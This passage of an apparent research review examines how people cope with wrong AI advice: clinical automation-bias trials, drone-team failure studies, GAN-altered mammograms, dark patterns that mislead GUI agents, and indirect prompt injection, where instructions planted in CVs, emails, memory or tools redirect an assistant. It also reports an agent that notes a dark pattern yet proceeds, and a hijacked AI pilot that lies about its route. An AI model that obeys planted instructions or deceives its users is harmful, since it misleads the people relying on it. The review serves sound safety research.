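When the AI's suggestions are correct, the three groups are almost equally accurate, even though the inexperienced group had five months of practice on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging. A hospital that checked its staff only while the AI was working well might conclude that a beginner with AI is as good as a specialist with AI. When the suggestion was wrong, even the specialists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. If the AI's accuracy dropped from 90% to 70%, and each group's accuracy with correct and with wrong suggestions stayed the same, the inexperienced group's overall accuracy would fall by 12 percentage points and that of the most experienced group by about 7.

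Nobody in this experiment read mammograms without AI, so it can't show how many of the 12 the specialists would have graded correctly by themselves. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes that comparison. Nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI flagged something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Judging by these totals, there were three readers at each level, so a single unusually independent specialist could account for much of the difference between groups.

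Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether experts are better than non-experts at resisting wrong advice from an AI. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. Of the 11 studies they found on expertise and clinicians' decisions, seven found no clear relationship and four reported that experts agreed with the AI less often, which can also mean rejecting good advice. Morey and colleagues write that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

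Experience probably reduces the harm from wrong AI advice in image reading, where specialists can often see the right answer for themselves. It would be risky to rely on experience in other tasks, or to assume that it removes the harm completely.

### Faces, and a model's own errors

In the radiology experiments, researchers decided where the AI would be wrong. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used the errors of a real face-recognition model. In the first of its three experiments, 94 participants recruited from universities judged whether the two photographs in each of 192 pairs showed the same man. The model was wrong on 14 pairs (7%).

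Each participant did one block of 48 pairs without AI and three blocks with it. Kokje and colleagues told participants that the AI was 95% accurate in one block and 70% accurate in another, and gave no figure in the third, but they used the same model in all three. Participants did better with AI than without it when they were told 95% or given no figure. When they were told 70%, the gain was just short of statistical significance in the pairwise comparison (p = 0.056).

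The accuracy figure participants were given for the AI also affected how they handled its errors. Kokje and colleagues' regression implies that a typical participant who was told 95% judged about 95% of pairs correctly when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. For a participant told 70%, the figures are about 94% and 79%. Scepticism therefore helped when the AI was wrong more than it hurt when the AI was right. But the AI was right on 93% of the pairs, so on these estimates the small loss outweighs the larger gain, although the overall difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. With an AI that fails much more often, giving participants the lower figure would probably work better.

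Wrong advice may not explain the whole gap between 95% and 73%, because the pairs that a face-recognition model gets wrong may also be hard for people. Each participant saw only 10 or 11 wrong predictions, so the estimates of w are imprecise.

Kokje and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on face matching. In one, by Fysh and Bindemann, participants did better with accurate predictions even when told to ignore the AI, so people may not be able to set advice aside once they have seen it. In another, by Carragher and Hancock, participants relied more on the more accurate of two systems without being told how accurate either was, but they still did significantly worse when the advice was wrong. People with AI did not outperform the AI alone in any of the earlier experiments.

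### Flawed answers from language models

A language model can support a wrong diagnosis with a fluent argument, which may make the error harder to spot than a wrong label on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could choose whether to consult suggestions from GPT-4o. One group's suggestions were free of errors, and the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model, and the physicians with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

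The newsletter AI-Rx reports average scores of 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones, which contained errors in three of the six cases. It gives the difference as 14 percentage points, although the averages are 11.6 points apart. The larger figure may come from a statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 23 points.

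The course did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. Both groups had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped at all. The trial also had no group working without AI, so we don't know how the physicians given flawed suggestions would have scored alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the same 46 physicians with and without a language model. With the model, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to correct advice 64.3% of the time (RAIR) and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time (RSR). So when the model contradicted a correct answer, they abandoned it about a third of the time.

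Physicians were more likely to follow the model, whether or not it was right, when they judged that a cited source supported its answer. RAIR was 77% with such support and 34% without it, while RSR was 35% with support and 92% without it. This is an association, and the causation could partly run the other way, because physicians who already found the answer convincing might be readier to see support for it in the source.

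An experiment can also miss the harm if it measures the wrong decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw wrong cancer-risk estimates alongside breast images. Their BI-RADS grades did not get significantly worse, but their decisions about how to manage the patient did. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, the residents changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

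### Whether wrong advice is worse than none

In all the experiments, people were less accurate when the AI's advice was wrong than when it was right. This is nearly inevitable because anyone who ever follows advice will sometimes follow bad advice. Comparing their accuracy with that of unaided people on the same cases is more informative.

| Experiment | Where the AI was wrong | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong advice |
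|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | Cancers called normal | 97.3% | 67.0–79.3% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Cancer-free images called abnormal | 48.6% | 14.0–19.5% |
| Alberdi and co-workers | Cancers the software missed | 46% | 21% |
| Aneurysm study, inexperienced readers | Harmless findings flagged | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Aneurysm study, very experienced readers | Harmless findings flagged | 63.3% | 63.3% |
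| Skin cancer study, 109 clinicians | Wrong diagnoses | 49% | 34% |
| Trip planning, 258 people | Misleading advice | 47.3% | 45.7% |

Wrong advice was worse than none in every row except the one for very experienced aneurysm readers, though the trip planners lost less than two points. Other studies with an unaided baseline found the same. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and co-workers in which systematically biased recommendations also made clinicians less accurate.

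The size of the loss is much harder to predict. People who are usually right have more to lose, as the radiologists did on the cancers that the AI called normal. But in three of the table's rows, accuracy starts between 47% and 49%, then falls by about 2, 15 and 30 percentage points. The trip planners had to give their own answer before seeing any advice, which may have protected them. They also differed from the clinicians in their task, their training and the kind of AI they used, so the table can't show whether answering first was the reason.

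Despite these errors, the skin cancer clinicians and the participants in the face-matching experiment were more accurate overall with AI than without it. But the results mean that a person reviewing an AI's output is not the same safeguard as a person working independently. If a hospital uses its radiologists' accuracy when reading scans alone to estimate how many AI errors they will catch, the estimate will usually be too high. For the four cancers in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the hospital would have expected radiologists to miss about 3%, but they missed up to 33%.

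### Are laboratory errors too frequent and too cheap?

The AI was wrong on 13% of images in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the main set in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and half the cases one group saw in the GPT-4o trial. A product in routine use may fail much less often. Participants who follow bad advice in an experiment also don't harm a patient or risk a lawsuit. These differences from routine use matter, but they aren't good reasons to dismiss the results.

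The total harm from wrong advice depends on how often the AI is wrong. Bernstein and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 0.87 for AI on chest radiographs, which means that it misses 13 cancers in 100. If radiologists missed 33.0% of those 13 instead of 2.7%, wrong advice would add about four missed cancers per 100. If the AI missed only two in 100, wrong advice would add about 0.6. The net effect also depends on how many cancers correct advice helps radiologists find.

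But people may well become more likely to follow any particular error as errors become rarer, because they have less reason to check. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors affect people's willingness to use an AI. In the study, 577 American adults saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written description, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid their study money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and earned 50 cents if it succeeded.

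Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five, so people rely less on an AI that fails more often. An experiment with many planted errors may therefore understate how readily people accept a rare one.

The adjustment was small, though. Someone who ignored risk and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted their own success as well as the tool's. Bids after failures on simple diagrams differed from bids after failures on complex ones by about a cent, which was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, since a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. The experiment measured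 willingness to use a tool, not how well people caught its errors, so it is only indirect evidence of how well human-AI teams perform when the AI fails.

Real consequences could change radiologists' behaviour in either direction. They might check more carefully for fear of missing a cancer, or follow the AI more for fear of having to explain in court why they overruled it. The results on keeping and deleting records tentatively suggest the second effect. Bernstein and colleagues say they could not reproduce the legal and professional risks of practice. They also note that their participants were probably less tired than radiologists on a clinical shift, so the laboratory may have been the easier setting.

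Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging about AI advice overall. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians at the healthcare provider Penda who had a language-model tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Patient safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. This is good evidence that such a tool can help in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the tool is wrong, because the study compared all visits with the tool to all visits without it. Safety reports also miss bad advice that nobody notices, and the nursing experiment suggests that people often fail to notice it.

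## Faults that unfold over time: noticing, adapting and recovering

Most experiments on wrong advice treat each error as a separate event, but many real faults persist. For example, an AI that misreads images from a new scanner will keep misreading them until someone notices the problem, finds the cause and fixes it. The harm depends on how long those steps take, as well as on how often clinicians follow the bad advice.

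### The stages of a fault

In the worked example, the team normally scores 89.5%, but drops to 67.5% when the new scanner cuts the AI's accuracy to 50%. Suppose the clinician reads 60 scans before she suspects anything. She reads another 30 warily while she looks for the cause, then ignores the AI for the next 210, until engineers repair it. After the repair she ignores it for 100 more because she no longer trusts it. These numbers are invented to illustrate where the losses arise.

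| Stage | Scans | Team's accuracy | Errors beyond the normal number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault unnoticed | 60 | 67.5% | 13.2 |
| Fault suspected, cause unknown | 30 | 77.5% | 3.6 |
| AI ignored until the repair | 210 | 80.0% | 20.0 |
| AI repaired but still ignored | 100 | 80.0% | 9.5 |

The fault causes about 46 extra errors. The largest share comes from the stage in which the clinician does everything right, because she works without good advice for so long. Noticing the fault still helps, since the first 300 scans would produce 66 extra errors instead of 37 if she suspected nothing until the repair.

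Researchers can measure each stage separately:

- Time to detection runs from the start of the fault to the first sign that the person suspects it, such as a question or an extra check. Here it is 60 scans.
- Time to diagnosis runs from detection until the person identifies the true cause, here 30 scans. Some people never do, so the share who name the right cause matters too.
- Change of reliance is how much c and w, the person's accuracy with right and wrong advice, move after detection.
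- Depth is the largest shortfall from normal performance, here 22 percentage points.
- Time to return runs until performance is back within a stated margin of normal. It is 400 scans from the start of the fault, or 100 from the repair.

A team can also stabilise quickly but perform worse than before, as the clinician does when she starts working alone. Kim (2018), in slides on military pilots and automation under cyberattack, therefore describes recovery by how long it takes and how good performance is afterwards compared with normal operation.

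### Why the first failure is costly

Checking a reliable machine takes effort and repeatedly finds nothing wrong, so people tend to check less the longer it works well. They also lose track of the work the machine is doing for them. For example, a pilot who has left the altitude to the autopilot may not know the altitude when she has to take over.

The main attempt to measure this drawback is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and co-workers, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss in a reply to Kaber. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or took on later stages. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

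Onnasch and co-workers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the automation worked, people tended to perform better with the more automated systems (0.51, from 16 experiments). When it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, they tended to perform worse with the more automated systems (−0.34, from nine experiments). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

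The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that chose the action, where the figures were 0.68 and −0.90. Onnasch and co-workers conclude that people should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions where failures are a serious concern. This is sensible advice, but judging by the correlations for individual studies, the −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments. Rankings also show only the direction of an effect, so a hospital couldn't use them to estimate how many points of accuracy it would lose.

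Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex workplace, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. A control room has colleagues, alarms and written procedures that a laboratory lacks. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and none had practised with failures. The objection is a good reason not to forecast the loss at a particular site from these results, but a weaker reason to assume there would be no loss, since a site's good performance on normal days doesn't show how its staff would cope with a breakdown either.

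The meta-analysis may understate the problem for an AI that gives advice. Everyone can see a complete breakdown, and it forces people to take over, but when an AI starts giving wrong answers in the usual format, nothing forces the clinician to change what she does.

### When errors become rarer

Even if people catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as those errors become rarer, the number of errors that reach patients can still fall. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10 scans in 100 and the clinician catches 40% of these errors, so 6 get through. An AI that is wrong on fewer than 6 scans in 100 would let fewer errors through, even if she caught none of them.

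This counter-argument is strong when errors are isolated and equally serious. People can miss at most all of the errors, so there is a limit to how much harm their inattention can do.

Lasting faults have no such limit, because they can go unnoticed for any length of time. Suppose one system develops a fault every month and its wary users notice each one after 20 cases, so that 240 cases a year are affected. A more dependable system develops only one fault a year, but its users don't expect faults and take 500 cases to notice, so about twice as many cases are affected. An organisation that buys a better AI should therefore worry less about whether staff catch each isolated mistake, and more about how soon they would notice that the AI had started making many. The limit also fails if the rare errors are unusually harmful, or if an attacker waits until people trust the system before striking.

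### A drone crew with an artificial pilot

Some of the most detailed experiments on teams that face one fault after another used a simulated drone. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) summarise three of them in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the aircraft, and a photographer took pictures of ground targets. They communicated by text chat and had to agree on an altitude and airspeed for each target.

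In the third experiment, the navigator and the photographer believed that the pilot was an AI. In reality a trained experimenter in another room played the part, using a restricted vocabulary modelled on a real software pilot. Each team flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. Three things went wrong:

- In automation failures, a display lost information that a team member needed, such as the distance to the target.
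- In autonomy failures, the pilot gave its teammates wrong information or did the wrong thing.
- In the cyberattack, near the end of the last mission, the hijacked pilot flew to a site known to be dangerous and claimed to be going elsewhere.

In *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021), teams faced one automation failure and one autonomy failure in each mission from the second onwards. To overcome a failure, the team had to find a solution and take a good photograph within about 400 seconds.

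Teams handled the cyberattack poorly and coped better with automation and autonomy failures. As the missions went on, they overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures. In their summary of 20 teams, Demir, McNeese and Cooke report these results without percentages, so the size of the differences is unclear.

In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, a short paper on 22 teams, Demir, McNeese and colleagues measured the timing of recovery. They used the times of chat messages to estimate how long a team took to devise a new way of working and how long it took to put that into practice, and expressed both as shares of the 2,400-second mission. Teams were again more resilient to automation failures than to autonomy failures.

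Demir and colleagues suggest three reasons. A failed display was more obvious, and at least one team member would tell the others about it. The pilot's abnormal behaviour was harder to recognise as a fault, so diagnosis took longer. And people may have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little. That last reason doesn't fit well with the questionnaire results in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), which showed that trust in the pilot fell over time, even as teams got worse at overcoming its failures. People can keep following a partner they distrust, but the later autonomy failures may also have been harder.

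The design leaves that question open because no team flew the same missions without failures. The cyberattack result is also hard to interpret because teams met the attack only once, in the last mission, which had 20 targets instead of the usual 11 to 13. Novelty, workload and fatigue could all have contributed to the poor result, along with the pilot's false claims.

### Which teams recovered

The communication a team needed depended on the type of failure. When a display failed, all three members had to exchange information so that someone with a working display could supply what was missing. When the pilot behaved incorrectly or came under attack, the navigator and photographer had to correct it repeatedly.

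Demir, McNeese and Cooke compared two teams in the last mission. In the better team, every member sent more messages during each failure, and the team overcame every failure, including the attack. The weaker team also sent more messages during the automation failure and overcame it. But its navigator sent none during the autonomy failure, and its photographer did not respond to teammates' needs during the attack and may not have noticed the attack.

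The researchers also measured how repetitive a team's communication was. For each minute they recorded who had sent a message, then calculated "determinism", which is 0% if the pattern never repeats and 100% if it repeats perfectly. They conclude that teams did best when they were neither rigid nor chaotic, and became more flexible during failures. In the two-team comparison, determinism was 48% for the better team and 54% for the weaker one. They call the better team more rigid, but by their own definition its lower score means it was less rigid. Either way, a six-point difference between two teams is weak evidence.

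The second experiment gives better support because it varied the pilot. Ten teams had the real software pilot, ten had an ordinary participant, and ten had an experimenter whose script prompted teammates for information at the right moments. Teams with the scripted pilot overcame more unexpected problems than the other two groups, which did equally well. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* describes teams with the software pilot as working rigidly and reorganising less. An AI that requests information at the right moments may therefore help its human partners recover.

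Cause and effect are harder to separate in the third experiment. People who notice a fault have something to talk about, so frequent messages could result from early detection rather than cause recovery. If so, telling silent teams to talk more would help only when someone had already seen the problem.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

A person may know that something has gone wrong without knowing which part of the system is responsible. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with 26 people who played a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players had five aircraft to allocate over at most seven one-minute steps, with 30 seconds for each decision. They could follow the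 state of the battle but learned the result only at the end.

Neither adviser gave the best available recommendations. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as enemies arrived, but players scored higher when they sent aircraft later and a few at a time. The timing of the attack had less influence on the score.

After a bad game, players who kept the same approach to defence often switched from attacking early, as the attack adviser recommended, to attacking late. They made that switch much less often after a good game (p = 0.002). They were changing the timing of their attack, which mattered less, and keeping the approach to defence that did more damage. Players also became more defensive after heavy losses, although holding back on defence tended to score better.

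Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser, but they inferred the blame from how people played. After every game they asked players whether each adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but they did not analyse those answers for this paper. A player who attacks later after a defeat may want some aircraft in reserve, without blaming anyone. The "right" correction is also uncertain, because Parakh and Feigh identified the best strategy from the scores in these games and did not prove that it was optimal.

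There is firmer evidence that people's corrections often missed the decisions that had hurt them most. Delayed feedback makes this likely wherever several tools contribute to one outcome. For example, a hospital that learns of a missed cancer months later has to work out whether the fault lay with the AI that read the scan, the AI that prioritized the worklist, or the clinician.

A team's work can suffer even when neither AI adviser is faulty on its own. Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, tested people who worked with two AI agents and found that the joint work got worse when the agents had incompatible models of each other. Replacing the adviser that looks responsible might not fix this kind of fault.

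### Learning where an AI errs, and relearning it

Diagnosis is easier for someone who already knows what the AI's ordinary mistakes look like. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that two properties of those mistakes affect how well people learn them and how well the team performs: how many conditions it takes to describe where the AI errs, and whether it errs there every time. For example, people learn more easily that an AI is always wrong about blue squares than that it is wrong about some small blue squares with thick borders.

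Two AIs with the same accuracy can therefore be very different to work with. *Beyond Accuracy* was published in 2019, but *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little prior research has compared different patterns of AI error.

Knowing an AI's error pattern can become a handicap when the pattern changes, as it did for some players in the object-sorting game from the other 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues. After the 75th of 150 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, and their scores improved. For example, an AI that had been wrong about all blue squares was now wrong only about small ones. Players did worse when the update introduced errors on objects the AI used to get right.

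A better AI could do so much damage because the game paid 4 cents for accepting right advice but deducted 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. Before the update, a player who knew the pattern perfectly would accept 80 of every 100 recommendations, all of them right, and earn $3.20. If the new AI's 15 errors per 100 all fall on objects that the player trusts, and she carries on as before, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents. Once she has learned the new pattern, she can earn $3.40.

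She therefore loses 3 cents per object while she is unaware of the change, and gains only 0.2 cents per object after she has adapted. To come out ahead, she has to relearn the pattern within about five of the 75 remaining objects. This is an extreme case, because real players know the pattern imperfectly and some errors usually stay where they were. But it shows that the time taken to adapt can matter more than the improvement.

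Players' performance in the experiment rose as they learned the AI's errors, levelled off, dropped after the harmful update, then recovered and levelled off again. But they found out after every object whether they had gained or lost money. Clinicians rarely get feedback that quickly, so their recovery could take much longer.

### Slow drift

The AI changed abruptly in the sorting game, and each drone failure had a definite start. But data often shift gradually, for example as a hospital's patients get older, so no single day looks different from the day before.

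A calculation shows how much harder slow drift is to notice than a sudden fault. Suppose the clinician reads each scan before she sees the AI's answer, and is right 80% of the time whether or not the AI is. She and an AI that is right 90% of the time will disagree on 26% of scans. If a new scanner cuts the AI's accuracy to 50%, they will disagree on 50%, and this change will exceed twice the usual chance variation within about 13 scans. If drift instead lowers the AI's accuracy to 80%, they will disagree on 32%, and the change will take about 210 scans to stand out as clearly.

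These figures assume that she keeps a perfect count, which nobody does in ordinary work. If she looks at the AI's answer first, she will also agree with it more often, which weakens the warning. Software could keep the count for her, but only if she records her own opinion before she sees the advice.

People who notice drift and correctly suspect that the AI handles unfamiliar cases poorly still need to do better on those cases themselves. The 2021 experiments by Han Liu and colleagues suggest that human-AI teams often can't outperform the AI on such cases, even though it performs worse on them.

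### Distrust after the repair

In the scanner example, the clinician made 9.5 extra errors after the engineers had fixed the AI. If she ignored the repaired AI for about 140 scans, she would make as many extra errors as she did during the 60 scans in which the fault went unnoticed. Such underreliance harms performance just as following bad advice does, but an experiment that ends when the AI is repaired won't measure the harm.

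Milder wariness can improve the team's accuracy overall. Suppose she uses the repaired AI but stays as wary as she was while looking for the cause, with a c of 0.90 and a w of 0.65. The team then scores 87.5% on normal days, only 2 points below its old level, and if the same fault returns, it scores 10 points more than it did the first time. Her extra caution raises overall accuracy if the AI is faulty for more than about one scan in six, and lowers it if the fault is rarer.

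The drone experiments can't show how long such distrust lasts, because the pilot kept failing until the end. Losing trust in it was reasonable, and Demir and colleagues' 2021 paper cites an analysis by Grimm and co-workers in which trust and reliance fell in high-performing teams but stayed fairly constant in low-performing ones. McNeese and colleagues, however, found that trust declined at every level of performance and was lowest in the low-performing teams. An earlier report, *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, found that low- and medium-performing teams also trusted their human teammates less. That might mean that distrust of a faulty AI spreads to human teammates, or simply that people in struggling teams rate everyone lower.

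People can also come to trust an AI teammate more while their team does worse than all-human teams. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three steer a simulated spacecraft through rings. Ten teams consisted of ordinary participants. In the other twelve, the third member was an expert human presented as an AI. Over three sessions, participants came to see the supposed AI as more helpful and trustworthy. The number of rings their teams passed did not differ significantly from that of the all-human teams in the first session, but was significantly lower in the second and third.

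Qin and colleagues' experiment shows why a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for measuring recovery, although they introduced no faults and so did not measure recovery themselves. A hospital would have to compare how clinicians handle right and wrong advice before and after a fault to find out whether they have recovered from it.

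## When an attacker makes the AI wrong: does the person catch it?

Research on adversarial examples usually counts an attack as successful once the model gives a wrong answer. But when a person makes the final decision, the attacker also needs that person to accept the wrong answer, as Fan and colleagues point out in their paper counting how rarely this research deals with people. Testing the model alone can therefore overstate the damage.

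The argument that people protect the team assumes that people and models have different weaknesses. It has four premises:

1. The attacker's alteration fools the model.
2. It does not fool the person.
3. The person examines the input for themselves instead of only reading the AI's output.
4. When the person's own judgement conflicts with the AI's output, the person follows their own judgement.

Two of these premises already appear in the equation for yes-or-no tasks, w = h₀·RSR. The second concerns h₀, how often people would be right on their own where the AI is wrong. The fourth concerns RSR, how often they keep a correct answer when the AI contradicts it. The third adds another factor, because people may accept some outputs without looking at the input at all. If ℓ is the share of attacked cases that they examine, then

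w = ℓ·h₀·RSR

Suppose the clinician examines 90% of the attacked scans, would read 80% of them correctly on her own, and keeps a correct answer 65% of the time when the AI disagrees. Even with these fairly high rates, w is only 0.47, so more than half of the attacks succeed. If the attacker alters the scans so convincingly that she would read only 30% correctly on her own, w falls to 0.18.

A person can stop an attack without noticing it. If faint noise makes the AI miss a tumour that is still plainly visible, a radiologist can report the tumour and assume that the AI made an ordinary mistake. She can also notice something odd and still accept the wrong answer. Experiments on attacks often measure whether people notice the attack, which doesn't show whether they reject the wrong answer.

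### Altered images

The argument that a person will catch the AI's mistake is strongest when an attack adds noise without changing the medical content of an image. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, suggest that experts may easily catch such an attack, because the AI's answer won't match what they see. They didn't test this, and instead studied attacks that are harder to catch, which change the medical content itself.

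Zhou and colleagues built a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They used it to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and to remove it from mammograms of cancer patients. Their diagnostic model classified 363 of 438 test images correctly, but it misclassified 251 of those 363 (69.1%) after they were altered. Removing cancer worked especially well. The model missed 42 of the 44 cancers it had detected in the original images.

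The model may have mostly been reading the altered images correctly, even though what they showed was false. Zhou and colleagues also scored it on what those images appeared to show, and its AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on the real images. AUC measures how well the model separates cancer from non-cancer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who looked carefully at the same altered images could easily make the same mistake, and having different weaknesses from the model would not help her.

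Five breast-imaging radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and labeled each one real, not real, or impossible to tell. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, with the difference between the two images shown for each pair, and repeated the test on 440 new images.

| Experience | Altered images recognised, before training | Real images recognised, before training | Altered images recognised, after training | Real images recognised, after training |
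|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

On average, the radiologists recognised 46% of the altered images before training and 49% after, but the share of real images they recognised fell from 83% to 78%. One radiologist clearly benefited. Another caught more altered images mainly by becoming more suspicious of all images, and the least experienced one got worse at spotting altered images. Experience did not predict who did well before training. At that stage, the radiologists recognised between 24% and 68% of the images from which the network had removed a cancer, perhaps the most dangerous kind.

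These rates are probably higher than a hospital would see, because Zhou and colleagues asked the radiologists to judge whether images were real, and half the images were altered. In a clinic, altered images would be rare and nobody would be looking for them. Their rarity would also make false alarms a problem. If one mammogram in a thousand were altered, even the radiologist with the best overall accuracy, who had seven years' experience, would doubt about 84 genuine mammograms for each altered one she caught. But clinicians usually have notes and earlier scans, which could expose a tumour that has appeared or vanished implausibly.

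Fan and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers made images that deceived both models and people who had little time to look. The second premise is therefore weaker for a radiologist hurrying through a long list of scans.

### What separate tests leave out

The radiologists in Zhou and colleagues' experiment never saw the AI's answers and did not diagnose anyone, so the experiment shows how a model and people each perform on altered images, but not how they perform as a team. Fan and colleagues make this criticism of most attack studies that include people.

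The model gave a wrong diagnosis on 69% of the altered images it had previously read correctly, and the radiologists failed to recognise 54% of altered images. If the two kinds of failure were independent, about 37% of the alterations would get past both. The true figure is probably higher, because the most convincing alterations are likely to deceive both model and radiologist, and the radiologist may be less suspicious when the AI's diagnosis matches what the altered image appears to show.

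Experiments that also test the AI and the person separately avoid this guesswork. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI agent, people, and people supervising the agent on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box. Designers usually aim dark patterns at people, not AI, but these patterns can damage a team's result in the same way as other hostile input. In one case, an agent asked to subscribe to a content creator agreed to personalised advertising because it treated this consent as a necessary step.

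Tang and colleagues first tested six agents on 16 kinds of dark pattern, then used the best one for the comparison with people. A person supervising the agent could watch it, override it and let it resume. The results support the idea that people and AI fail differently. People gave in to dark patterns through habit and mental shortcuts, while agents missed them because of how they worked through a task. Sometimes an agent mentioned the dark pattern in its written reasoning but carried on to finish the task.

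Supervision helped people and agents avoid more of the dark patterns, but some still worked on the two together. Supervising also took mental effort and narrowed people's attention. This weakens the third premise, because a person concentrating on the agent's actions may not look at the rest of the page.

### Text that only the AI reads

A language-model assistant may read emails, web pages and documents on its user's behalf. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions for the assistant in that material. These instructions would rarely fool a person. For example, a recruiter who found a sentence in a CV telling an AI to rank the applicant first would probably reject the applicant. But people use such an assistant to avoid reading everything themselves, so they may not see the instructions.

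The largest experiment on this is *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 303 people online and gave each of them three of nine realistic tasks, which included choosing a job applicant, writing a medical report and booking travel. Each task came with an assistant that the researchers had compromised. In five tasks the assistant read material containing planted instructions, and in the other four the attack affected its memory or one of its tools. The researchers had checked beforehand that the attacks nearly always worked on the assistant.

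Most participants in Li and colleagues' study reported noticing nothing wrong with the assistant's output, even when an alert had interrupted them to warn about it. Li and colleagues asked participants after the tasks whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The rate was 8.6% among people who saw a general notice about risks at the start, 20.0% among those who saw a reminder with every answer, and 25.0% among those who had to acknowledge an alert that interrupted suspicious output. Fewer could describe what had gone wrong, 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert.

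The percentages are probably shares of tasks and not of people, since another table in the paper shows that 85 of 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack. The paper also reports the sizes of the three groups inconsistently, as about 100 people each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. The low overall rate is still fairly reliable, but the differences between the warnings are less certain.

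Whether the final work is correct matters more than whether the person noticed the attack. Participants noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in the medical task, so Li and colleagues write that over 92% got through. But a participant could have corrected the report from their own knowledge without noticing the attack. Every task also contained an attack, so the experiment does not show how often people would have called the assistant's output unusual when there was no attack. Some of the 8.6% may have been reacting to something else.

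The alerts helped much more with cover letters and web searches than with travel bookings and email. With alerts, the noticing rate rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues think this is because some outputs are harder to check than others. Anyone can reread a letter, but checking a recommended journey means comparing prices and routes again. This is plausible, though if the smaller group sizes are right, 15% is only three people out of 20 and 50% is ten.

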